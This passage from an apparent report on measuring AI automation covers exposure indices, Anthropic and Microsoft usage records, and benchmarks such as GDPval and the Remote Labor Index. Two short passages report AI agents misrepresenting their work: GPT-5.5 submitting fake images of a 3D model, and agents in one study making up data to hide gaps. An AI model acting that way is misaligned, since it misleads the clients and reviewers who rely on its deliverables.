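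The added evidence and job descriptions mostly raised or lowered the scores as a whole and did little to improve their ranking of tasks. The largest difference from the 2023 scores came from how much credit to give tasks that need software nobody has built yet. In the version of the index that the researchers adjusted to match records of Claude use, fewer workers count as exposed than in 2023 if these tasks get half credit, and more do if they get none. The researchers argue that no data can settle which credit is right, because it depends on whether the user wants to know about potential or about the present. For measuring the share of work that AI does now, giving these tasks no credit seems right.

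### What the US government has adopted

The Bureau of Labor Statistics used exposure scores internally before it published any. Its slides show that projections staff used Felten's index, and later the 2023 scores, to identify the occupations that generative AI was most likely to affect. Staff used the scores to choose which occupations to examine more closely and didn't put them directly into the forecasts. The bureau's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections* explains that the bureau generally assumes technology will advance at its historical pace and departs from this only where there is convincing evidence. The bureau has made most of its AI-related changes in computing, the arts and media, business administration and law.

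In August 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics published its own ratings of how exposed occupations are to AI. Its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (2026) describes how it combined five existing sources, some based on judgments of what AI could do and others on records of its use. The bureau converted each source's scores into percentile ranks to make their different scales comparable, and used a clustering method to sort occupations into four groups.

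The bureau says that a category doesn't estimate how likely employers are to adopt AI, how many workers AI will replace or how much productivity will grow, and that it doesn't separate automation from augmentation. The source ratings of what AI could do are based on capabilities from mid-2023 at the latest, so the criticism by Lund and colleagues applies to the newest official figures too. The bureau also warns that the records of use may overrepresent early adopters, and that different models or prompts might have produced different ratings.

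A percentile rank compares an occupation only with other occupations, so if AI became twice as good at every task tomorrow, no occupation would change rank. The categories can help a state decide which workers need support first, but they can't show whether AI is advancing. According to the California Employment Development Department's *EDD Issues Statement on New U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistic AI-Exposure Categories*, California is working to combine its employment data with measures like these.

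O*NET may soon have its own ratings of AI exposure. Putka and colleagues recommended 16 indices in June 2026, but O*NET hasn't committed to any of them. Four would rate whether AI has the knowledge or skill an occupation requires, or whether a particular skill is related to AI. The other twelve come in pairs, with one index for automation and one for augmentation. They cover individual tasks, helpful behavior such as training a colleague, whole occupations and job advertisements.

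Rating automation separately would improve estimates of the automation share, because a rating of whether current AI can do a task without human approval is much closer to what the formula requires than a rating of whether AI saves time. Putka and colleagues also want models to rate each occupation as a whole, because adding up separate task ratings misses how tasks depend on one another.

Several models would each rate every item more than once, and the spread between their ratings would give a measure of uncertainty. O*NET could rerun the ratings whenever its task lists or the models changed and show users the trend. The problem Yin and colleagues identified would return each time a model was replaced, and Putka and colleagues recommend testing every replacement before using it. They also propose comparing the new indices with earlier ones and with expert ratings. Agreement with earlier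 indices alone would be weak evidence, because language models often produced those using similar rubrics.

### Why exposure isn't an automation share

An exposure score records a rater's judgment, on a particular date, of which tasks AI could speed up by more than a chosen amount. Even a perfectly accurate score would not measure the fraction of work that AI does.

The table shows three hypothetical jobs, each with ten tasks of equal length. In all three, employees use AI on everything.

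| Job | Time AI saves on each task | Does a person take part? | Exposure score | Automation share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | Yes, in every task | 0% | 0% |
| B | 50% | Yes, in every task | 100% | 0% |
| C | 100% | No | 100% | 100% |

A and B are almost the same job, but their scores are as far apart as possible. B and C have the same score, although B still needs someone all day and C doesn't need anyone. The rubric's example of prescribing allergy medication is closer to B. According to the rubric, a model can suggest diagnoses and write the prescription, but a doctor still has to make the final decision.

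Actual use of AI on the job also lags behind exposure. General pediatricians score 48% on the 2023 scale, but a given clinic may not use AI, or may lack the software that some of the exposed tasks would need. To account for this, some newer measures combine exposure scores with records of use, and forecasters who use exposure to estimate economic growth add assumptions about adoption and cost.

Exposure scores could be used more modestly, as an upper limit on automation. If AI can't halve the time a task takes, it probably can't do the whole task alone. On that reasoning, language models could have automated at most about 47% of tasks with 2023 technology (the average zeta from the human raters), and the share they did automate was presumably far lower.

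The ceiling isn't firm, however. The halving test requires equal quality, but a company may accept a chatbot that answers customers less well than its staff did because it is much cheaper. The 47% average is a share of tasks, and those tasks may take up a larger share of people's hours. The ceiling also rises as AI improves, so one based on a model that could read only 2,000 words at a time could easily be lower than the true share in some occupations in 2026.

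## Matching records of AI use to tasks

Records of what people use AI for come closer than exposure scores to measuring the share of work that AI has automated. The best-known records are in the Anthropic Economic Index, published since early 2025, which matches samples of Claude's traffic to O*NET tasks.

### From a conversation to a task

The January 2026 report *Economic primitives* (Anthropic, 2026) used two samples from the week of November 13 to 20, 2025. The first was a random sample of one million conversations from free and individual paid accounts on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat website. The second contained one million records from the programming interface (API), through which companies' own software sends requests to Claude.

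Claude answers a fixed set of questions about each conversation, and Anthropic's researchers see only the totals, not the conversations themselves. To protect privacy, the system also leaves out any group with fewer than 15 conversations or fewer than 5 user accounts. A task that only a few people brought to Claude that week therefore doesn't appear in the data.

Claude identifies the O*NET task that best matches each conversation. There are too many task statements to compare them all each time, so the method Anthropic introduced in 2025 arranges them in a tree. Claude chooses a broad group of tasks, then a narrower group within it, and continues until it reaches a single statement. If a user pastes in a page and asks for the errors to be marked, Claude will probably choose one of the proofreader's or editor's tasks. Each statement belongs to an occupation, so the match also assigns an occupation,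 but Claude usually can't tell what the user's occupation is.

Claude also sorts each conversation into one of five types, which Anthropic groups under automation and augmentation.

| Type | What happens | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Directive | The user hands over a task and Claude completes it with little back-and-forth | Automation |
| Feedback loop | Claude does the task and the user gives feedback when needed | Automation |
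| Task iteration | The user and Claude work on the task together | Augmentation |
| Learning | The user asks for information or an explanation | Augmentation |
| Validation | The user asks for comments on their own work | Augmentation |

"Automation" has a looser meaning here than in the formula for the automation share, where it means work that AI does without a person. Asking Claude to translate a paragraph into French counts as directive, and so as automation, even if the user then checks every word. The label describes the style of the conversation, and the records don't show what the user does with the translation afterwards.

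In February 2026, 46% of the conversations were for work, 42% were personal, and 12% were coursework. Claude matches personal conversations to O*NET tasks too, so a question about a football score can count toward an occupation.

### What the index has found since 2025

The next report, *Learning curves*, in which Anthropic (2026) studied the week of February 5 to 12, extended the main series to four samples.

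| Sample | Ten commonest tasks, share of chat | Ten commonest tasks, share of API | Chat conversations labeled augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 21% | No API sample | 56% |
| August 2025 | 23% | 28% | 47% |
| November 2025 | 24% | 32% | 52% |
| February 2026 | 19% | 33% | Slightly above 52% |

The most common task in November was modifying software to correct errors, which made up 6% of chat conversations and about 10% of API records. The chat sample contained just over 3,000 different tasks, about a sixth of O*NET's list.

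The share of chat conversations labeled automation rose from 41% in January 2025 to 49% in August, then fell to 45% in November. Anthropic first read the August figure as a sign that people were delegating more, but later concluded that it overstated the speed of the change. About three-quarters of API records in November counted as automation, as expected, since software sends most of these requests. That share fell sharply the following February.

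The fall from 24% to 19% does not by itself show that AI was spreading to more kinds of work. Part of it came from programmers moving from the chat website to Claude Code, a coding agent whose traffic goes through the API. Coursework also fell, partly because students in some countries were on holiday, and new users brought more personal questions. The shares also can't show growth in use, because they always add up to 100%. If people doubled their use of Claude for every task, the shares would stay the same.

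In Anthropic's early work, 36% of jobs had some AI use in at least a quarter of their tasks. The figure rose to 49% in the January 2026 report and barely changed in the February data.

The 49% figure combines all the reports, so a task that has appeared in any sample stays in the count. As long as the task list and the old classifications don't change, the figure can't fall. Suppose a job has eight tasks, and people used Claude for one of them in January 2025 and a different one in November. The job now counts as having AI use in a quarter of its tasks, even if the first task never appeared again. The rise from 36% to 49% therefore can't show how much AI use grew. The flat result in February is more informative, because it means another million conversations added very few new tasks.

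A task needs only 15 conversations to be included in the data, and the most common task had about 60,000. The figure for jobs counts a task with 15 conversations the same as one with 60,000.

The index's latest update, dated June 26, 2026, replaced the week-long samples with continuous sampling. In the accompanying report, Anthropic explains that chat transcripts no longer fully capture how people use AI, because so much of the work now happens in long sessions with agents. The change should give better data, but it makes comparison with the earlier weeks harder.

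### Effective coverage and observed exposure

Anthropic's economists have developed two scores that deal with some of these problems. The January report introduced "effective AI coverage", the percentage of a worker's day that Claude could complete successfully. For occupation $k$ it is

$$C_k = \sum_i t_{ik}\, s_i$$

where $t_{ik}$ is the estimated share of working time that task $i$ takes up, and $s_i$ is Claude's success rate on it. Tasks missing from the Claude data count as zero. The time shares combine Anthropic's estimates of how long tasks take with O*NET's frequency ratings.

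Accounting for the time each task takes raises the coverage of some occupations and lowers that of others. Only two of data entry workers' nine tasks appear in the Claude data, but one of them, reading documents and entering the data, takes up most of their time, so their effective coverage is among the highest. Radiologists also score higher than their number of covered tasks would suggest, because interpreting images and writing reports fill much of their day. Microbiologists score lower because the half of their tasks that Claude covers does not include the laboratory work that takes longest.

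The success rate is based on Claude's own judgment of whether it completed the task, and was 67% for chat conversations and 49% for API records in November. Users presumably avoid giving Claude tasks they expect it to fail, so its success rate on all the work in an occupation is probably lower.

Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, two of the economists behind the index, call their other measure "observed exposure". It combines the 2023 ratings of what language models could speed up with records of what people use Claude for. In simplified form,

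$$O_k = \sum_i t_{ik}\, r_i\, u_i$$

where $r_i$ is the 2023 rating of the task and $u_i$ measures its use in the Claude data, with automated use counting for more.

A hypothetical data entry worker spends 60% of her time entering data, 10% checking entries and 30% on tasks that don't appear in the Claude data. Claude succeeds at data entry 70% of the time and at checking 60% of the time. Her effective coverage is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.6, or 48%. For observed exposure, suppose that the 2023 ratings are 1 for both tasks, and that automated use counts in full and augmented use half. If people use Claude to help with data entry but hand the checking over to it entirely, her observed exposure is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1, or 40%.

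Neither score measures the share of data entry that AI does, because both could be the same whether one in a hundred data entry workers used Claude or all of them did.

Observed exposure still gives much lower scores than the older measures. The average occupation scores 0.51 on the version of the 2023 ratings that gives full credit for tasks needing extra software, but 0.08 on observed exposure. The median observed exposure is zero to two decimal places, so about half of all occupations have almost no observed exposure in the Claude data.

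### Microsoft's broader categories

Tomlinson and colleagues (2025) did a similar study with about 200,000 conversations from 2024 between people and Microsoft's assistant, Copilot. They matched conversations to O*NET's 332 intermediate work activities instead of task statements. They recorded what the user was trying to do separately from what Copilot did. For example, when someone asks how to fix a printer, the user is trying to repair equipment and Copilot is giving advice. People most often wanted help with gathering information and writing, and Copilot mostly provided information, wrote, taught and advised.

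Separating the user's task from what the AI does helps in measuring automation, because an AI that advises someone on repairing a printer has not repaired it. Anthropic's method would assign the whole conversation to one task, perhaps a repair technician's.

Broader categories also make it easier to find the right match. When a marketing manager asks an AI assistant to edit a letter, the activity is part of both her occupation and an editor's, so researchers can classify it without deciding which occupation she has. But the evidence then counts toward every occupation that shares the activity. If many office workers use Copilot to gather information, scores may also rise for occupations whose members gather information in quite different ways, such as fire inspection.

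### One company's customers

In *Who Uses AI?*, Yin and Ogut (2026) found that computing and mathematical occupations, which employ 3.4% of American workers, account for 32% of consumer conversations with Claude and 52% of enterprise ones. Food preparation employs 8.8% of workers but accounts for 0.7% of conversations.

Researchers built ten versions of occupational exposure from Claude and Copilot data and used each to estimate how employment changed after ChatGPT's launch. The largest estimate was 1.9 times the smallest. A one-standard-deviation rise in exposure lowered employment by 0.12 percentage points with the earliest Claude consumer data and by 0.22 points with the latest. Versions of observed exposure built from the consumer and enterprise data gave estimates with opposite signs, although only the consumer results were statistically significant.

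Yin and Ogut then replaced each occupation's share of conversations with its share of employment. This removed 93% of the estimated effect for observed exposure and 42% for Copilot, whose users are more like the workforce. The occupations that looked most exposed changed from statistical assistants, programmers and actuaries to customer service representatives, office clerks and cashiers.

I wouldn't read the second list as the true ranking, though.

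Reweighting ranks large occupations high partly because they are large, and Yin and Ogut note that it reduces a score made only of conversation shares to employment shares. Cashiers can therefore rank high even if AI does little of any cashier's work. Reweighting also doesn't account for differences within an occupation. Accountants who use Claude may spend their days differently from those who don't, and no representative survey links workers' time to O*NET tasks closely enough to check.

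Defenders of usage data point out that observed exposure is related to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' employment projections, while the 2023 ratings alone are not. Reweighting shrinks that relationship from 0.70 to 0.38 percentage points of projected growth for each standard deviation of exposure, but doesn't remove it. Because the projections are forecasts, agreement with them is weaker evidence than agreement with actual changes in employment. Yin and Ogut also think the records are useful for the narrower purpose of showing what active users do with AI, in more detail than any survey can.

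### Conversations in the wrong category

Classification errors matter most when many conversations end up in a few general-sounding tasks. Yin and Ogut report that Bick and colleagues found more than 15% of ChatGPT conversations assigned to the task "Edit written materials or documents", although only 1.6% of workers are in occupations that have this task. Teachers, lawyers and managers all edit documents, but O*NET may not list editing among their tasks, in which case the classifier counts their conversations as editors' work. The top 5% of tasks accounted for 57% of use in the chat data, but only 19% when Bick and colleagues asked workers directly.

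Much of the AI use in other occupations is matched to editors' tasks. This makes the count of tasks reached by AI too low and overstates how much AI is used for editors' tasks.

Anthropic describes its classifications as accurate in direction but not exact. It checked them against a researcher's judgment on a small set of chats that staff could read because the users had submitted feedback. For API traffic, it used internal and artificial examples. Between the August and November samples, it also changed the Claude model that does the classifying, and it says such changes usually have modest effects. The automated share of chat moved by only four percentage points between those samples, so even a modest effect could explain some of the change.

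In 2026 Anthropic let three outside research groups run their own questions on about 250,000 conversations. In *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude*, its account of the pilot, Anthropic acknowledges that a badly worded question can put conversations in misleading categories, and that these errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the conversations. The groups tested their questions on a public collection of chats, but it contained more casual and creative use than Claude's traffic, and some questions that had worked there failed on the real data.

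Some of the pilot's findings were reassuring. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that Claude's estimates of how long tasks take correlated with the times developers had needed in an earlier study. A Stanford group found that people set the direction in nearly three-quarters of conversations and usually adapted what Claude produced. This supports treating most chat use as help for a person, whatever label a conversation has.

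### Counting the work that people still do

Even perfectly classified records from every AI company would not be enough to calculate an automation share, because they don't show how much of the same work people do.

AI companies' records alone don't show what share of a task AI does. Suppose AI proofreads a million pages in a month and nobody checks its work. AI's share is 50% if people proofread another million pages and 1% if they proofread 99 million, but the companies' records would be identical in both cases.

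The same gap affects measures of how often people use AI. A task might appear in the Claude data because a few dozen accountants tried Claude for it once, or because thousands use it every day. Effective coverage accounts for how often workers do a task, but not how often they give it to AI.

Anthropic has tried to compare records of AI use with tasks in scientific research. Its *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) analyzed about 207,000 research sessions. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026), 33.7% of Claude sessions involved data analysis, which takes up an estimated 27.6% of researchers' time. Relative to the time it takes, researchers evidently use Claude somewhat more for data analysis than for their other work. But these percentages are shares of different totals, Claude sessions and researchers' time, so they are consistent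 with Claude doing 2% of all data analysis or half of it.

A single company can count the hours worked by both its employees and its AI agents. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August the hours worked by interactive AI agents at the company outnumbered employees' hours by 6 to 1. That is 86% of all hours, but it isn't the share of work automated, because an agent's hour isn't equivalent to a person's. One employee can run several agents at once, and some of what the agents produce is work that nobody would otherwise have done. Calculating the automated share requires knowing how many hours people would have taken to do the same work, which is harder to estimate.

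Wilmers and colleagues also found that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Some of that output must go unread, so the agents' work is closer to automation in the strict sense than most chats are.

### Sessions that cover many tasks

The index's method suits short conversations about one task. An agent session may include several tasks, and one task may take several sessions. When a programmer asks an agent to add a payment page, the agent does research, coding, testing and corrections in response to that single request. In the API data, Claude Code splits such work into many small calls, and the classifier labels each call as a separate task. The same work could therefore appear as one task in a chat and as dozens in the API sample.

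When people change how they use AI, records of that use can make it look as if their tasks have changed. A study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026 found that the share spent on debugging fell by nearly half, while people increasingly used it to run code, analyze data and write documents. The need for debugging probably didn't fall by that much. Anthropic describes a shift toward handing over work from start to finish, and if an agent fixes its own errors along the way, there may be no session to classify as debugging.

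The product also affects how much people delegate. In the June data, the median chat that produced a blog post or article had 13 rounds of back-and-forth, compared with one human prompt in the median Claude Code session that did so. An automation figure based only on the chat website would miss this greater delegation in Claude Code.

Lee, Cheon and Kim (2026), in *Who Delegates to AI?*, study delegation through "skill files" rather than conversations. Programmers and other users write these files to tell an agent how to do a particular kind of work, and many publish them on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Writing a skill file takes more commitment than typing a question. The researchers started with 3.8 million files and kept about 888,000 after removing duplicates, files unrelated to work, files with missing or very short descriptions, and some others.

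Software turned each file's description and each of nearly 18,000 O*NET tasks into a list of numbers representing its meaning, so that the similarity of any two could be calculated. An occupation's score is

$$\text{AAI}_j = \sum_{t} w_{jt}\, \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{s} \text{sim}(t, s)$$

where $w_{jt}$ is the importance of task $t$ in occupation $j$, $|S|$ is the number of skill files, and $\text{sim}(t,s)$ is the similarity of the task to file $s$. Computer programmers score highest, at 0.191, and oral surgeons lowest, at 0.041. The index has a rank correlation of 0.56 with a measure of what AI could do and only 0.26 with observed exposure. Among occupations that require a master's degree or more, scores fall as pay rises.

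The formula averages over all the files, so if 1,000 files matched a task perfectly and the rest were unrelated, the task would score about 0.001. A task therefore scores high by slightly resembling the typical skill file rather than by having many files written for it. That may be why management analysts, whose tasks have very general descriptions, rank third. A file may also be published without anyone using it. The index is better evidence of what work enthusiasts think is worth delegating than of what work agents do, and its developers intend it only for comparing occupations.

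### Asking people as well

Because its records are limited, Anthropic began surveying its users in April 2026 and linked the answers of about 9,700 people to samples of their Claude sessions. People estimated how much of their work AI could do entirely on its own, choosing among five bands from "almost none" to "nearly all". In most occupations their estimates were higher than observed exposure and lower than the 2023 ratings. More than a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their work tasks within a year.

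Linking the two sources shows a weakness in assigning occupations by task. Managers were 23% of respondents, but management tasks were only 4% of sessions. Managers evidently use Claude mostly for other tasks, such as writing or coding, which the index counts as use by writers and programmers.

The survey is less helpful for measuring automation because Anthropic asked what AI could do, and a person who thinks AI could do half of her job may still do all of it herself. The respondents were also unusual, as about 30% worked in computing and mathematical occupations, compared with 4% of American workers, and only 12% were women. Anthropic suggests that its survey reaches people who use AI more than most, which would help explain why their estimates exceed observed exposure.

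National surveys include people who don't use AI, but they are usually too small to give reliable figures for detailed occupations. One proposal is to add questions about AI to the American Time Use Survey, in which the Bureau of Labor Statistics asks a random sample of people to account for a whole day, activity by activity. This would provide an estimate of the hours people spend with and without AI, which AI companies can't supply.

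The survey's diary largely treats paid work as one activity, so the new questions would have to ask what people were doing at work as well as whether they used AI. Several thousand people respond each year, which could be enough to describe broad groups such as office and administrative workers but too few to say much about proofreaders. The diary would also miss work that AI does with nobody present, so statisticians would still need records from the companies that run the agents to estimate it.

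## Testing AI on samples of listed tasks

Anthropic's success rates come from Claude's judgment of its own work. A more direct method is to give an AI a task and have someone who knows the job judge the result. This is slow and expensive, so researchers test a sample of tasks and generalize from it. Results vary widely between tests. In 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 85% on one well-known test and 6% on another.

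### Workers judging answers to O*NET tasks

Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, ran the largest test based on O*NET's task list. They had GPT-4 pick out which of 18,786 tasks a language model could speed up by at least 10%. This is an exposure rating with a low threshold, and about 63% of the tasks met it, including many that only partly involve text.

A task statement is too general to hand to an AI, so GPT-5 wrote six examples of each task. Each example described one situation in about 150 words, with all the facts needed to deal with it. GPT-5 also checked that each example represented a meaningful part of the task and needed only a written answer, and rewrote any that failed either check. The researchers dropped 232 tasks because they had too few usable examples.

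They then collected answers of up to 700 words from 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025. The judges were people in the United States with at least six months' experience in the occupation. Each judge chose a task from their occupation's list, confirmed that the example was realistic and representative, and rated answers from five models without being told that AI had written them. A rating of 1 meant starting again from scratch, and 4 to 6 meant the answer was useful after editing. Unlike the halving test, this study's standard for success required an answer that a manager would accept without edits, which meant a rating of 7 or higher.

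The published results come from the first wave of a survey meant to reach 11,536 tasks, and cover 6,648 tasks, 12,078 examples and about 61,000 ratings. The models' answers were at least minimally sufficient in 60% of cases, at least as good as an average worker's in 50%, and better than an average worker's in 27%. These averages include small and old models. On tasks that take a person an hour and a half, the success rate of the best models available at the time rose from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to more than 70% by the third quarter of 2025.

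AI did only slightly worse on long tasks than on short ones. The fitted curve gives a success rate of about 63% for tasks that take a person one hour, 57% for eight-hour tasks and 53% for forty-hour tasks. METR found a much steeper decline on software tasks, which matters for forecasts of AI research.

Because the curve is flat, doubling a task's length lowers the success rate by only about two percentage points, and a model that is two points better can do tasks twice as long at the same success rate. The study's finding that the length of task models can do at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months therefore sounds more dramatic than it is. Mertens and colleagues prefer to measure progress by the success rate itself, which rose by 8 to 10 points a year.

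The design of the test may be one reason the curve is so flat. A judge may think a task would take a person a week, but much of that week might go into finding facts that the model is given in 150 words. The model also answers in only a page or two. The 700-word limit could have made the curve steeper by making answers to long tasks worse, though 84% of answers were under 600 words.

Success also varied by field, from 50% in legal work to 69% in installation, maintenance and repair. The test covers only the parts of a repairer's job that can end in a written answer, so the higher rate doesn't mean AI is better at repairs than at legal work.

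### GDPval

OpenAI's test, GDPval, has fewer tasks but more realistic ones. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) began with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. In each sector they chose the mostly digital occupations that earn the most in total. They had GPT-4o label each O*NET task as digital or not, and an occupation counted as mostly digital if at least 60% of its tasks were digital, weighted by O*NET's relevance, importance and frequency ratings. This gave 44 occupations, which together earn $3 trillion a year.

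Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote tasks based on their own work. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and the finished product that a professional delivered. The professionals matched their requests to O*NET tasks so that the set would cover most of each occupation. The full set has 1,320 tasks, each taking a professional seven hours on average.

For 220 of these tasks, other professionals in the same occupation compared the AI's work with the human expert's without being told which was which. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. Some graders may have guessed anyway, since Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

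In the first results, the best model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, whose work graders rated as better than or as good as the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. GPT-5.2 reached 70.9% by December 2025 (Arora 2025, *GDPVAL*), and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reported 84.9% for that model in April 2026. The score rose by 37 points in well under a year, several times the annual gain that Mertens and colleagues measured up to August 2025. They projected success rates of 88% to 97% on their own tasks by 2030 and called this an upper bound because growth in computing power may slow, but GDPval's rise is a reason to doubt that success rates will stay within that bound.

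The 84.9% figure appears to come from the latest published comparison with professionals. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the July announcement of the next model, reports results on a variant of the test as Elo ratings, a chess system that ranks players by their results against each other. GPT-5.6 Sol is rated 1,748 and GPT-5.5 1,494. Under the usual formula, Sol would win about 81% of comparisons between the two, but the ratings don't measure how often either would match a person. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, from September, doesn't include GDPval results.

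Small differences in the scores mean little, because the graders often disagree. Two experts who compared the same pair of deliverables agreed 71% of the time. When Patwardhan and colleagues asked new experts to review the comparisons that GPT-5 had lost, the experts preferred its work in 23% of their ratings.

### Paid freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index takes its 240 projects from 358 freelancers on the website Upwork, not from an occupational list. The projects include architecture, animation, audio, data analysis and web apps. The AI gets the client's brief and files and has to deliver the finished project. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* defines the score as the share of projects in which human evaluators judge the AI's work to be at least as good as the paid professional's. The center, which built the index with the company Scale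 AI, calls this the "automation rate", although it measures what AI can do and not how much people use it.

The first two scores below are from 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese press report on the July update, and the third is from Anthropic's announcement of Claude Fable 5.2.

| Date | Best system | Score |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

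Some of the rise up to July came from better tools and support for the AI. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, the agents had more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project, and a second AI that criticized drafts like a demanding client. Fable 5 also had a budget of up to $150 per project, while other models had $50. The scores therefore don't isolate improvements in the model, though it's reasonable to test a model with good tools, since a client would use them too. US export controls interrupted Fable 5's test after 218 projects. If it had failed the other 22, its score would have been 14.6%, still well above the next model's 8.3%.

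For now, the evaluators have to be people, because AI graders overrated GPT-5.5 almost threefold when the center tried them. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted fake images of a 3D model, and evaluators could detect this only by opening the model and inspecting its geometry.

### Why the scores differ so much

GPT-5.5 scored 84.9% on GDPval and 6.3% on the Remote Labor Index, so the gap has to come from differences between the tests. The most obvious one is the kind of work. GDPval has many documents, spreadsheets and slides, while the index includes a lot of design work that requires specialized software and visual judgment. Even on GDPval, GPT-5 lost mostly because of formatting.

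Task length explains less than it seems to. The median freelance project in the index takes a person 11.5 hours, longer than most GDPval tasks, and GDPval scores fall as tasks get longer. But projects in the index that take people longer are not consistently harder for AI, and in the O*NET study, making a task ten times longer lowered scores by only about seven points.

A whole project may be harder because every part has to be good enough. If a project has ten parts and the client rejects it when any of them is bad, an AI that gets each part right 76% of the time, independently, would deliver an acceptable project 6% of the time. At 92% per part, it would succeed 43% of the time. A moderate improvement in each part could therefore explain most of the jump from 6% to 41%. This model is rough, because it predicts that projects with more parts fail more often, which is hard to reconcile with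 the finding about length.

The quality of the brief may also affect the results. The experts revised GDPval's requests over an average of five human reviews, and a freelance client's brief is probably less polished.

The standard for passing also makes a large difference to the scores, though it matters more for the gap between the O*NET study and the other two tests than for the gap between those two. GPT-5 lost 61% of its GDPval comparisons, but the second group of experts judged its work unusable in about 29% of those losses, or about 18% of all its deliverables. The same work would therefore score 39% if it had to match a professional's and about 82% if it only had to be usable.

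People don't always pass such tests either. In *OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (2026), a test of office tasks, human annotators scored zero on 29% of tasks and more than half marks on only 21%. GLM-5.2, the model that most often got more than half marks, did so on 14%. Without the human scores, the models would have looked much further behind people than they were.

### Which tasks a test can cover

All three tests leave out work that is hard to put into a file. In the O*NET study, the model can't open files, use software or talk to anyone. GDPval excludes tasks that need extensive tacit knowledge, confidential personal data, proprietary software or communication between people. *Beyond the Hype*, a United Nations University article, says the Remote Labor Index leaves out customer service, project management and live interaction because they are even harder to automate. That is debatable for customer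 service, where many companies already use chatbots, but conversations are harder to grade than documents.

GDPval's 220 graded tasks involve 208 different O*NET tasks, or about 1% of the list. They are a reasonable sample of the digital products that well-paid occupations deliver, but they aren't a random sample of the whole list, so the pass rate can't simply be applied to the other 99%. The O*NET study comes much closer to sampling the list, but it relies on invented examples and short answers.

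An average pass rate also doesn't show how successes are distributed across tasks. A 60% rate could mean that AI always succeeds at six tasks in ten, or that it succeeds six times in ten at every task. In the first case a company could hand over those six tasks and stop checking them, but in the second it would have to check everything. Mertens and colleagues tested at most two examples of each task, too few to distinguish these cases for any particular task.

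### What the brief supplies

A proofreader has to find out which style guide the publisher uses and whether the author's odd spellings are deliberate. When an AI is tested on proofreading, the person who writes the brief does this part of the job by including this information, and the AI's pass rate doesn't account for that work.

Patwardhan and colleagues tested GPT-5 on versions of their requests cut to 42% of the original length. The short versions left out details such as where to find the data in the files and how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse on them, mainly because it struggled to work out the context.

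Newer systems can find out more for themselves. OpenAI describes GPT-5.6 as drawing context from a company's Slack messages and Google Drive, and GPT-6 Astra as asking questions when the answer could change the result. But a gap remains. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on Epoch AI's own work tasks, and none met the institute's standard for its employees. This was a small test at one workplace, and a research institute may be stricter than most employers, but the tasks were work that someone there needed done.

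### From passing a test to doing the work

Even when AI usually succeeds, a person may still have to check its work. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated what this costs. A professional took 404 minutes on average to do a task, and about 109 minutes to review a deliverable. If a person gives the task to AI once, reviews the result and redoes it when it isn't good enough, the expected time is

$$M + R + (1-w)H$$

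where $M$ is the AI's time, $R$ the review, $w$ the AI's win rate and $H$ the time the person needs to do the whole task. For GPT-5, with a win rate of 39%, this comes to about 5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or 360 minutes. A pass rate of 39% therefore saved only 11% of the person's time. With GPT-4o, which won 12.5% of comparisons, the person would have been faster without AI.

If the win rate were 85% and review time stayed the same, the total would fall to about 174 minutes, including 109 minutes of review. Even if the AI never failed, a person who reviewed everything would still spend more than a quarter of the original hours, and the automation share of these tasks would still be zero.

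Whether a company can stop reviewing the AI's work depends on how much its failures cost. The second group of experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's losses, or just under 2% of all its deliverables, as catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. A review cost $86 on average, so skipping it would save money only if a catastrophic mistake cost less than about $4,700, even without counting less serious failures. Newer models presumably make fewer catastrophic mistakes, which raises that limit. For many companies, for example in medicine or law, such a mistake would still cost more.

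An experiment with 2025 models suggests that checking takes a lot of time in practice too. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao et al., 2025) compared 48 freelancers with four AI agent setups on 16 computer tasks. The agents were at least 88% faster and 90% cheaper, but their work was worse and they sometimes made up data to hide gaps. Freelancers who used AI to help with parts of their usual process worked about 24% faster, while those who handed the work over to AI were about 18% slower, largely because they had to check and fix the results.

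Cost can also keep a company from using an AI that passes these tests. Connecting the AI to the company's data can be expensive, and a small firm may not have enough of the work to justify the expense.

A hypothetical publisher has cognitive work that would take 1,000 hours a week without AI. The table shows what happens to those hours between the test and automation.

| Step | Share that remains | Hours |
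|---|---|---|
| All cognitive work | | 1,000 |
| A test can cover it | 60% | 600 |
| AI passes the test | 70% | 420 |
| The publisher uses AI for it | 50% | 210 |
| Nobody checks or corrects the result | 30% | 63 |

The pass rate is 70%, but the automation share is 6.3%. If AI also did 40 of the 400 untested hours of work without supervision, perhaps by answering routine emails, the share would be 10.3%. The test would then have missed almost 40% of the automation.

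If the pass rate rises to 90% and nothing else changes, the share rises only from 6.3% to 8.1%. But the publisher would probably also respond to better results by using AI more and checking it less. If it used AI for 70% of the work that AI passes and left half of that unchecked, the share would triple to 18.9%, although the pass rate rose by less than a third. To estimate an automation share from pass rates, researchers would have to measure use and checking in the same workplaces at the same time.

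## Adding tasks up into one percentage

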